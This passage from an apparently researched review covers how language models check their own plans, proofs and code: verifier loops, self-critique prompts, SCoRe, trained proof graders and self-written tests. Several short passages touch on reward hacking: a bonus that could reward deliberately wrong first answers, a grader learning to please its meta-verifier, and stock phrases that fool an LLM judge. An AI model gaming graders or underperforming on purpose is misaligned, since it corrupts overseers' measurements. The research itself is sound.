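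Much of the gain remained without any feedback. In the resampling runs, GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer. With 15 tries, this matched or nearly matched the best feedback on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and it kept about 70% of the gain on the Game of 24 and 60% on Blocksworld. Resampling also costs less, because the prompt does not grow with each failure. Stechly and colleagues used the saving to allow 150 tries on the Game of 24 and solved 70% of the problems. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate earlier method in which the model proposes and rates partial solutions, had solved 74% at about the same cost.

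Without the program, the extra attempts helped little. Taking the most common of 15 answers left every score within two points of a single attempt's, whereas voting had clearly helped on school arithmetic. Voting works when correct answers match, but a planning or graph problem usually has many solutions, so even the correct answers may split the vote.

A sound verifier can still reject correct answers. In one transcript, GPT-4 had to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6. Its third answer, 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4) × 1, was correct, but the program rejected the reply as malformed because it began with a sentence of explanation. GPT-4 then dropped the final "× 1", which left one of the numbers unused, and needed four more corrections to finish. The program accepted no wrong answers in this transcript, but it was incomplete because it could not parse a correct one.

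In an appendix, Stechly and colleagues report a test in which they told GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving a verdict. On the Game of 24, false acceptances fell to 0.2% and false rejections to 4.3%. The self-critique loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% reached with a program as the checker. The checks used 17 times as many output tokens. The same change did not help on graph colouring (0%) or Blocksworld (53%), and on Mystery Blocksworld it brought the score to 5%, about the same as a single attempt. So in 2024 GPT-4 could already check its own work well in one domain, where checking takes a few sums.

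### How far to trust an accepted answer

The score of a loop is the share of problems it solves. Someone who has to act on a plan also needs to know how likely an accepted plan is to be right. The formula for the generate-and-test loop gives that chance once it counts right answers instead of wrong ones. If p is the share of proposals that are right, s the share of right proposals that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

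ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

As before, the share is 100% when f is zero. The formula does not include the number of rounds. If every round is like the last, right and wrong acceptances occur in the same proportion in every round, so adding rounds makes the loop return something more often but does not make its results more reliable. The next table applies the formula to the measurements by Stechly and colleagues.

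| Domain and checker | p | s | f | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 84.5% | 18.6% | 75% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 79.3% | 10.4% | 29% |
| Game of 24, step-by-step check | 5% | 95.7% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 19% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 11% |

A checker must be far better on hard problems, because a smaller share p of the proposed answers is correct. Let s be the rate at which it accepts correct answers and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, f must be no more than 3.5% of s when p is 40%, and below 0.3% of s when p is 5%.

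The 75% for Blocksworld is too high. In the 2023 loop, 54 of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved were right, or 59%. One reason is that the test set used to measure the error rates included easy cases. GPT-4 rejected all 100 random plans but accepted 17 of the 45 wrong plans it had written, or 38%. With that rate and its 96% acceptance of its own right plans, the formula gives 63%. The 38% may also be slightly off as a rate per plan, because these plans may have already passed one check by GPT-4. The sample had 55 right and 45 wrong plans, the same split as the final plans of the 2023 loop.

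The formula also assumes that all problems are equally hard. Suppose GPT-4 gets half the problems right 80% of the time and the other half never, which still averages 40%. In the first round, 75% of accepted plans are right, as before. The easy problems soon finish, but the ones GPT-4 can't solve stay in the loop, and each new wrong plan may be accepted. After 15 rounds, just under half of the accepted plans are right. Extra rounds therefore make the accepted answers less reliable when the checker is fallible and the problems vary in difficulty. With a sound checker, the problems GPT-4 can't solve use up their rounds and the loop returns nothing, so the user at least knows that it has failed.

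Mixed difficulty also explains why resampling solved fewer problems than it would have if each try were independent. If each try at a Blocksworld problem had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries would be 1 − 0.6¹⁵, or 99.95%. Stechly and colleagues observed 68%. The predicted and observed rates were 93% and 40% for graph colouring, and 54% and 28% for the Game of 24. If the model has failed a problem ten times, the problem is probably hard for it, so the eleventh try has a lower chance of success than the first.

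Temperature could account for part of the gap. Stechly and colleagues resampled at a temperature of 1, since at zero the same prompt should return much the same plan every time. They do not give a temperature for the single tries, but the 40% is identical to the score that Valmeekam and colleagues obtained at zero. GPT-4 may well plan less accurately at 1. But if each independent try had the same chance of success on every problem, that chance would have to be only about 7% to give a total of 68% after 15 tries, and ten more tries would have raised the total to 85%. The total rose only to 72%, so most of the 32 problems left after 15 tries must have been very hard for GPT-4.

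### The LLM-Modulo proposal

The Arizona group built a general framework, LLM-Modulo, on these results. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models can neither plan nor verify plans on their own, but are good at proposing candidates. In LLM-Modulo, a model writes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, including whether each action can run, whether the timing works and whether the resources suffice. For PDDL problems, the hard critic can be VAL. Soft critics judge matters such as style or a user's preferences, which a language model can do. A plan counts as a valid solution once all the hard critics approve it. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, which may also push the model towards a different kind of plan.

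The framework is sound because of its hard critics, but whether it finds a solution depends on the model's ability to generate one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. Even in Mystery Blocksworld, every plan the framework returned was valid.

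People do not take part in the loop itself, because repeated prompting would take too much of their time and they might steer the model to the answer without noticing. They help beforehand instead. Once for each domain, a language model drafts the actions, preconditions and effects of the formal model that VAL uses, and an expert corrects and approves the draft. The user then helps to complete the description of each problem.

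The guarantee therefore depends on the expert's approval of the formal world model. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that a returned plan is correct according to the model VAL uses. If the expert fails to notice that the empty-hand condition is missing, VAL will certify plans that lift two blocks at once. The framework doesn't rely on the language model's judgement to check plans, but it does rely on a human to check the world model, which the language model helped to write.

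The second test, on a travel-planning benchmark, moved some of this work back to the model. With light human supervision, language models listed the kinds of critic the task needed and wrote code for the hard critics, such as the one that checks the user's budget. The loop raised earlier scores about sixfold, but GPT-3.5 had started at 0.7%, so its final score would still be only around 4%.

Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason to expect relevant criticism from a model that has learned only from correct examples and not from corrections. They allow that training could teach a model to verify plans, but without a guarantee that its verdicts are correct. The first serious reply to their position, however, did not involve training.

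### Checking one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, ran much the same loop at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The planning prompt contained 16 solved examples. The checking prompt contained the PDDL domain and told the model to look up each action's preconditions, verify that they hold, and write out the resulting state. The model had to end with one of three set verdicts. If it rejected the plan, the plan and the criticism stayed in the prompt for the next attempt, for up to ten rounds of correction.

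In one printed run of the procedure, the goal was to have block 1 on block 4, block 2 on block 5 and block 3 on block 2, and block 1 was already in place. Gemini first planned to put block 3 on block 2 and later pick up block 2 from underneath it. The check found that block 2 would not be clear at that step and rejected the plan. It also rejected the second plan, which lifted block 3 while block 5 was on top of it. The third plan achieved the whole goal in six steps but then picked up block 1 from the table, although block 1 was on block 4. The last plan took block 1 off block 4 and put it back, which was pointless but legal, and it passed the check. GPT-4's criticisms in the Arizona experiments were almost never this exact.

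The table gives the percentage of problems solved on several sets. The VAL column is for the same loop with VAL's feedback in place of the model's. The last column shows how much of VAL's improvement over a single try the model achieved alone. The runs in the first two rows used a majority vote over five checks.

| Problems | One try | Model checks itself | VAL checks | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
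| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 95% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 | all |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 30% |

In Mini-Grid, a robot uses keys to move between rooms. On Blocksworld in 2024, GPT-4's self-critique achieved about a third of the improvement that came from VAL's feedback (15 of 47 points).

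The gap between Gemini's scores with its own checking and with VAL was larger on the harder version of each domain. One would expect this if the model makes occasional slips, since checking longer plans takes more lookups. On Mystery Blocksworld, checking was hardly the problem, since the score was also about 37% with VAL's feedback. Gemini wrote too few good plans when the names were misleading, which better checking cannot fix.

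Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the checking prompt in stages and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. In every version, the model solved about 56% of the problems on its first try. In the next table, each row from the second to the fifth removes something more.

| Checking prompt | Solved after the loop |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of checks, five votes | 84.6% |
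| Worked examples, single check | 79.7% |
| No worked examples | 79.5% |
| No domain definition either | 74.4% |
| No three-step instruction either | 64.0% |
| Only "verify the plan as chain-of-thought" | 57.5% |

The last prompt still asks the model to reason its way to a verdict but no longer tells it to verify each action. This vague prompt produced a gain of 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The gain was probably small because the model approved most of the plans it saw, as GPT-4 had done in 2023. Each round takes two calls to the model, one to plan and one to check. The loop made about 6,100 calls with the full instructions and no worked examples, but only 3,400 with the vague prompt. The average run therefore ended after fewer than two rounds, although 44% of the first plans were wrong.

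Even the best version sometimes approves wrong plans. Bohnet and colleagues report that false acceptances are the most frequent error and build up over the rounds, while false rejections are very rare. The mixed-difficulty calculation predicts this pattern. On the three-to-seven-block test, 20.5% of the self-checking loop's final plans were wrong, compared with 7.3% when VAL did the checking. When the VAL loop fails, it ends with a plan that VAL has rejected, so the user knows there is no solution yet, whereas the self-checking loop usually ends with a wrong plan that the model has approved.

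The difference from the Arizona results comes partly from the model and partly from the set-up. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini the Arizona group's checking prompts and a single solved example, with the problems in English, self-critique raised its score only from 18.5% to 19.2%. The step-by-step version of those prompts raised it from 20.3% to 29.7%. With the problems in PDDL, the original prompts raised it from 40.3% to 47.3% and the step-by-step version from 39.2% to 65.0%. Step-by-step checking had not improved GPT-4's score on Blocksworld, so Gemini was probably the better checker as well. The action-by-action prompt also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

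These results refute the general claim that language models cannot improve their plans by criticising them, but they leave the case for a sound verifier largely intact. A perfect checker was always available in Bohnet and colleagues' experiments, although they defend self-critique by arguing that such a checker is unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest. Their checking prompt contained the PDDL domain, the problem and the plan, which are all VAL needs to check a plan exactly with very little computation. Self-critique would be most useful where no formal domain exists, as when someone plans a holiday in ordinary language. In their comparison, the gains from self-critique were smaller with problems in English than in PDDL, and even the English problems had exact rules.

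The two groups' findings do agree that a model becomes a useful checker when it carries out the verification procedure step by step in writing, as GPT-4 did in the Game of 24 and Gemini did on Blocksworld. When a model gave a quick verdict, it tended to reject nearly everything or approve nearly everything, depending on the domain. This fits the suggestion that checking being easy in theory helps a model only if it runs the check. It also means that the findings apply to checking against rules that someone has already written down.

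### How well current models plan

All of these experiments used small problems. Those in the standard Blocksworld set have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), whose revised version includes models from 2026, tested models on much harder problems. It used 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt, no tools and no feedback, and VAL checked the plans. For comparison, three classical planners, which are search programs built for planning, had 30 minutes per problem.

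Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, while the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for the strongest models, at least when any valid plan is acceptable and computing resources do not matter. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and solved some of the problems in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

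Changing the names in a planning problem also hurts performance less than it used to. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, while GPT-5 dropped to 152 and GPT-4.1 to none. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar domain, such as Blocksworld, from its structure alone, so memory may explain some of its success. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the renaming. This considerably weakens the argument, based on Mystery Blocksworld, that language models only retrieve plans they have seen.

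The models' ability to plan at this level suggests that they can also check plans. Several of their valid plans have more than 200 steps. If a model made an error in 1% of steps, only about 13% of its 200-step plans would be valid, so the models presumably track the state very accurately. They may not always need to, however. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and built the goal from there, a repetitive strategy that requires little tracking.

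Corrêa and colleagues did not test the models as checkers, so their results do not show how many wrong plans a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro would accept. Its own wrong plans may be particularly hard for it to catch, because it reasons at length before it answers, and any checking it does along the way has probably already removed the errors it can recognise.

A weak checker does less harm when the planner is better. GPT-4 accepted 96% of its own correct plans and 38% of its wrong ones. If a checker has those rates and 40% of the proposed plans are correct, 63% of the plans it accepts are correct. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate of 68%, the figure rises to 84%. But Gemini's success rate varies widely between domains. It solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, so the checker would have no wrong plans to reject. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing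 boxes, it solved 15 of 45, and only 56% of the plans this checker accepted would be valid.

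## Training a model to check its own work

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told a model to check its work but had not trained it to do so, so the poor results may show only a lack of practice. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a strong model can often complete part of a mathematical proof when given the rest, even if it can't write the whole proof from scratch. Such a model fails to use some of its knowledge on its first attempt, so it should do better on a second attempt with the first in view. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, add that people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, and argue that language models can learn to do the same. Huang and colleagues were puzzled that a model able to correct its answer would get it wrong at first. On this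 view, that may happen because ordinary training gives the model no practice at improving an answer.

Reinforcement learning can give a model practice at checking its own work. The model writes several answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The results depend heavily on the scorer.

### Rewarding a better second answer

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method called SCoRe. The model answers a question, reads a prompt that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. During training, a program compares both answers with the correct one. During testing, the model gets no feedback from this comparison, so its second attempt is still intrinsic self-correction.

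"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tested supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each competition problem two times, using problems from the MATH dataset, and two methods turned those answers into training examples. STaR kept only the cases where the model had changed a wrong answer into a right one, while Pair-SFT paired wrong answers with right ones to the same problem. The table gives percentages of all 500 test problems.

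| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on successful corrections still changed some right answers to wrong ones. When the training examples also included right answers that stayed the same, the Pair-SFT model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

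As supervised training went on, the model also got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting its own, because training had changed the answers it gave. The same happened with programs. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised programs it had just written, the revisions lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

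Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch, because the model practises on answers it has just written, but it doesn't by itself stop the model from leaving those answers unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved together and the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt. A model can earn full reward in training either by learning to find and fix its mistakes or by learning to get the training problems right the first time and then repeating itself. Only the first gives it a skill it can use on the second attempt at a new problem.

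SCoRe makes the second strategy less attractive in two stages. In the first stage, it rewards a right second answer and penalises the model for letting its first answers drift from those of the untrained model. The first answers therefore keep their mistakes, and the model can only earn more by correcting them. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving aside a smaller penalty for drift, is

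r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. The next table uses 2 as an example.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −1 |

Without the bonus, a model earns as much for changing a right answer to a wrong one as for correcting a wrong one. With the bonus, correcting a wrong answer earns more than giving two right answers, so in principle a model could gain by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where 60.0% of first answers were right with or without the bonus. The bonus raised the accuracy of second answers from 62.6% to 64.4%.

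On mathematics, the second answer lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Spoiling fewer right answers accounted for 14.4 points of the improvement and repairing more wrong ones for only 1.2, so the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. After training, it repaired 14.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 2.3% of its right ones. At these rates, a second answer raises accuracy as long as first-answer accuracy is below about 86%, compared with 24% before training.

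The results on code look more like real repair. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. Accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. The model repaired 15.2% of the problems, about twice the 7.9% it repaired before training.

They also compared the trained model's revisions with an equal number of new attempts, which earlier work on self-correction had often not done. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions gained 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 solutions and their 16 revisions gained 10.5.

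SCoRe trains only one round of revision, and it may need a capable model to start with. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that adding the first-stage penalty made training collapse, with the reward falling to zero, and suggests this happened because small models can't correct enough to earn any reward. Training did not collapse for a small model that had supervised training first.

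### Learning to judge solutions

SCoRe rewards better answers, and any skill at judging them is a by-product. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the judging in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used three small open models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program marks them against the answer key. The model then reads a problem with one of its solutions and judges whether it is correct, earning a reward if its verdict matches the mark. Half the solutions in each batch are correct, so a model gains nothing by always approving. Chen and colleagues also drop problems that the model never solves, arguing that they teach it little.

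As a test of whether the skill carried over to another model's work, each model judged solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve problems | Trained to judge its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

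Training models to judge helped at every size, but the gain shrank from 16.7 points to 5.0 as the models grew. At 7 billion parameters, ordinary training in solving problems helped almost as much. Chen and colleagues argue that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model better at checking. The results for their two smaller models support this, but those for the largest do not, and the team lacked the computing budget to test bigger ones.

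A checker that is right 69.5% of the time is still weak. If it is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and 40% of the proposed answers are right, then about 60% of the answers it accepts are right.

Judging practice also helped the models solve problems. Across six mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge averaged 38.4%, against 38.9% for the one trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many words and symbols. When Chen and colleagues combined the verdicts of the smallest model trained to judge with a majority vote, its score on 500 MATH problems rose from 55.2% to 56.4%. The same step lowered the solve-only model's score from 54.2% to 53.0%.

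### Grading proofs without an answer key

A written proof has no final answer to look up, and a right conclusion can follow from bad reasoning, so Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek used expert scores to train a grader. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0. They then trained the grader to write an analysis of each proof followed by a score. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

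A grader rewarded for accurate scores could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, experts also scored the grader's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. Part of that rise may only reflect the first grader learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

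Shao and colleagues then used the grader to reward a model that writes proofs. They found that this model, when told to write a proof and assess it in one go, tended to rate its proof as correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. So they based 76% of its reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof can receive a reward of up to 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless, but receives nothing if the model rates it as perfect.

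As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new examples. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the human ones. The grader analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether each reported fault was real. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

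The finished model searched for proofs and accepted one only after it had passed 64 checks. Experts then graded the proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. This is the strongest evidence that trained self-checking can work without an answer key or a formal proof, but the scores measure the quality of the final proofs, not how often the model's checks were wrong.

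*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from NVIDIA that drops the reward for self-assessment and relies on separate checks by two specialised versions of its model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts give it full marks. Official graders gave it 30 of 42 points at the 2026 Olympiad, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own graders and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards both estimated about 32 points. The whole difference came from the two failed problems, so Moshkov and colleagues suspect a blind spot common to model graders. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference is only about two points on two proofs, and an estimate of 32 means that the graders had not judged those proofs complete.

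Trained graders look less impressive when their accuracy is measured directly. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained graders on 20,904 proofs and tested them on 238 that people had labelled. Training raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.8% for the smallest grader and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the largest. Approving every proof would have scored 59%. For training labels, they kept only proofs on which five verdicts from three models agreed, and had people check samples. The kept labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time. The checks took under 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 to label every proof by hand. The largest grader was more accurate than two of the models that had labelled its training data, which scored about 75%.

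Training can make a grader too ready to approve proofs or too ready to reject them. Early in training, Yang and colleagues' graders tended to approve proofs in a few words, and the usual way of weighting short answers reinforced the habit. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a grader trained only on its expert-labelled proofs would lean towards rejection, because most of those proofs were difficult and many contained errors. Its training data therefore also included repaired versions of faulty proofs, which models had produced using the experts' suggestions.

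### Rechecks that change nothing

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of thought before answering, check their work without being prompted to. Their training mostly rewards the final answer, so they can show whether useful checking appears by itself. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of four such models on four mathematics tests, using GPT-5 to classify each step. Often a third or more of the steps reflected on earlier reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of those reflections rechecked a result the model had already written, and about 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed it. The models also reflected most when taking the easiest test.

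That confirmation rate alone can't show that the checking is poor. If 90% of a model's intermediate results are right, a perfect checker will confirm 90% of them. Judging the checking requires knowing how many wrong results the rechecks confirmed, but the confirmation rate also counts the right ones. GPT-5 judged whether a recheck had found a real mistake, and it may have made errors too.

Other studies that track outcomes found that models rarely fix a wrong answer by checking it afterwards. In *First Try Matters* (2025), over 90% of reflections after a first candidate answer left it unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and final accuracy depended mainly on that first answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found only five wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 corrected by checking afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting. Models correct themselves more successfully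 before they reach a first solution. In *FoE* (2026), 67.1% of the corrections they attempted at that stage were genuine, while later ones mostly reworded the text and kept the error.

Long and colleagues also tried preventing the rechecks. They recorded past rechecks and whether each had found a mistake, and when the model began a new one that resembled the useless ones, they told it to move on. This shortened the reasoning by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy. Because the method still allows promising rechecks, the result shows that many rechecks are wasted but not that all are. The models that Chen and colleagues trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions, perhaps because they had learned when a check was worth making.

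### VAL as the reward

Models that write plans can be trained with a sound verifier, such as VAL. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small model, on 40,000 problems from ten planning domains. In the supervised version, the model imitated plans from a classical planner. In the other version, it had one round of imitation, then wrote its own plans and received rewards based on VAL's checks. A valid plan earned 1, a plan that missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan containing an impossible action earned −0.1. Unreadable output earned 0, slightly more than a plan that attempted an action too early.

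On new problems from the ten domains, the VAL-trained model solved 78.1% and the supervised one 82.9%. Neither model solved any of the 500 problems from two domains it had not seen. The plans for those domains were mostly readable and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. VAL's verdicts were correct throughout, so the failure did not come from a faulty reward.

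Belcamino and colleagues caution that ten domains and one small model may be too few for general planning skill to appear. They also trained a planner, not a checker. The model rarely proposed impossible actions, which hints that it had learned something about preconditions that carries over. PDDL domains can also be used to train a checker. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) does this by using a plan's domain to compute a score for every step. An action earns 1 if it belongs to a shortest plan, 0.75 if it is legal but belongs to none, and 0.5 if it forces the planner to return to an earlier state.

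### Where the signal comes from

Each of these methods relied on some judgement from outside the model in training, and they differ in how much.

| Work | What the model learned | What scored it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | revising answers and programs | answer key, program tests |
| Chen and colleagues | judging its own solutions | answer key |
| Belcamino and colleagues | writing plans | VAL |
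| Shao and colleagues | grading and writing proofs | experts' scores, then graders trained on them |
| Yang and colleagues | grading proofs | agreement of three models, with human audits |

A checker trained on an answer key or on VAL's verdicts gets its training labels from an external verifier. It can then check problems that have no answer key, but without VAL's soundness. Such a checker is valuable where the external verifier can't run, but there nobody has the labels needed to measure how well it works. Most of the evidence for transfer is between similar tasks, such as from one model's mathematics to another's or from one set of short programs to another.

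The best evidence that a model can learn without an outside signal is *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which rewarded a model for matching its own most common answer. This worked nearly as well as training on the answer key. When most of the model's answers to a problem were wrong, the majority answer still became correct about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. Individual errors in the reward seem to cancel out over many problems, since randomly flipping 30% of the true labels did not change the direction of training. However, rewards that favour one kind of response on every problem did measurably worse.

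This method suits planning domains poorly, because two correct domains can use different names and divide the actions differently, which splits the vote. Voting also won't remove an error that the model makes habitually, such as omitting the requirement that the hand be empty before picking something up. Training on outputs that the model itself approved carries the same risk. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports gains from such training, clearest for a 4-billion-parameter model, but warns that a model can approve its own flawed reasoning and then learn from it.

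When a learned checker supplies the reward, the model being trained can also learn to exploit the checker's errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's score from a weak judge rose much faster than its score from a stronger panel, and a better judge narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such judges, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B, as a judge, to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. A model could discover such phrases by accident during training.

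When a task has no answer key and no sound tool for checking answers, the remaining option is to train on expert labels, and the proof graders show that a modest number can help a lot. For planning domains, researchers could also take a domain that an expert has approved, delete a precondition, and train a checker to notice the omission. This method would still rely on the expert as the external verifier, and the checker would see only the kinds of omission that researchers had thought to create.

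## Programs checked by tests and specifications from the same model

Code can be run, whereas no program can detect a missing precondition in a planning domain. Running code gives a model outside information, because the interpreter (the software that executes the code) follows the rules of the programming language exactly, whatever the model meant. But this shows only what the program does. To judge whether the program is correct, someone also has to supply what it should do, either as tests, which give the expected result for particular inputs, or as a specification. Coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code by themselves, often write both the program and its tests.

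### A function and a test that agree

Suppose a shop asks a model for a function that calculates delivery charges and gives it one rule: "Charge $5 for shipping unless the order is over $50." The model reads "over $50" as "$50 or more" and writes a function and three tests.

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5

assert shipping(20) == 5
assert shipping(50) == 0
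assert shipping(80) == 0
```

All three tests pass, although a customer with a $50 order pays nothing instead of the correct $5. The tests run every line of the function and include the boundary, where a good tester would look first. The second test reaches the error, but its expected answer is wrong.

Running the code shows only whether the function and the tests agree. Suppose the model misreads a rule one time in five, the rule has only two possible readings, and the model reads it afresh when it writes the tests. The function and the tests will then share the misreading 4% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. In half of those disagreements the function is right and the test is wrong, so a loop that edits the function until the tests pass will break a correct function. If the model always uses its first reading for the tests too, the function and the tests never disagree, so the tests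 catch none of the misreadings.

### Repair from test results

In a self-repair loop, a model writes a program, runs tests, reads the failures and tries again. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but the model still has to work out what. Olausson, Inala and colleagues studied such loops in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). According to Haeri and Ghelichi's *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), the 2023 study found that the bottleneck was the poor feedback models give on their own code.

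Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much models gain from better feedback. They gave ten recent models chains of 20 consecutive requests taken from the histories of real Python projects, each building on the code the model had already written. A request succeeded if the code passed hidden tests based on those the projects' developers had written. Without feedback on their failures, the models completed 51% of the chains on average. Telling them only that verification had failed, and allowing one round of repair after each failed request, raised this to 59%.

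For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one such message led to a repair about 30% of the time, and repeating it for up to eight rounds raised this to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failing tests once worked as well as about three rounds of the bare message. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code, without the message, did not help. The gain therefore came from the information rather than the extra attempt, whereas in the planning experiments much of the gain from criticism came from having more tries.

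Those verdicts came from tests the models had not written. The models also ran their own tests before 97% of submissions, but these were far less informative. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing run of the model's own tests. The models' tests may have helped them fix errors earlier, which this comparison can't show, but by the time of submission a passing run gave the user almost no evidence that the code would pass the hidden tests.

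### Tests written before and after the program

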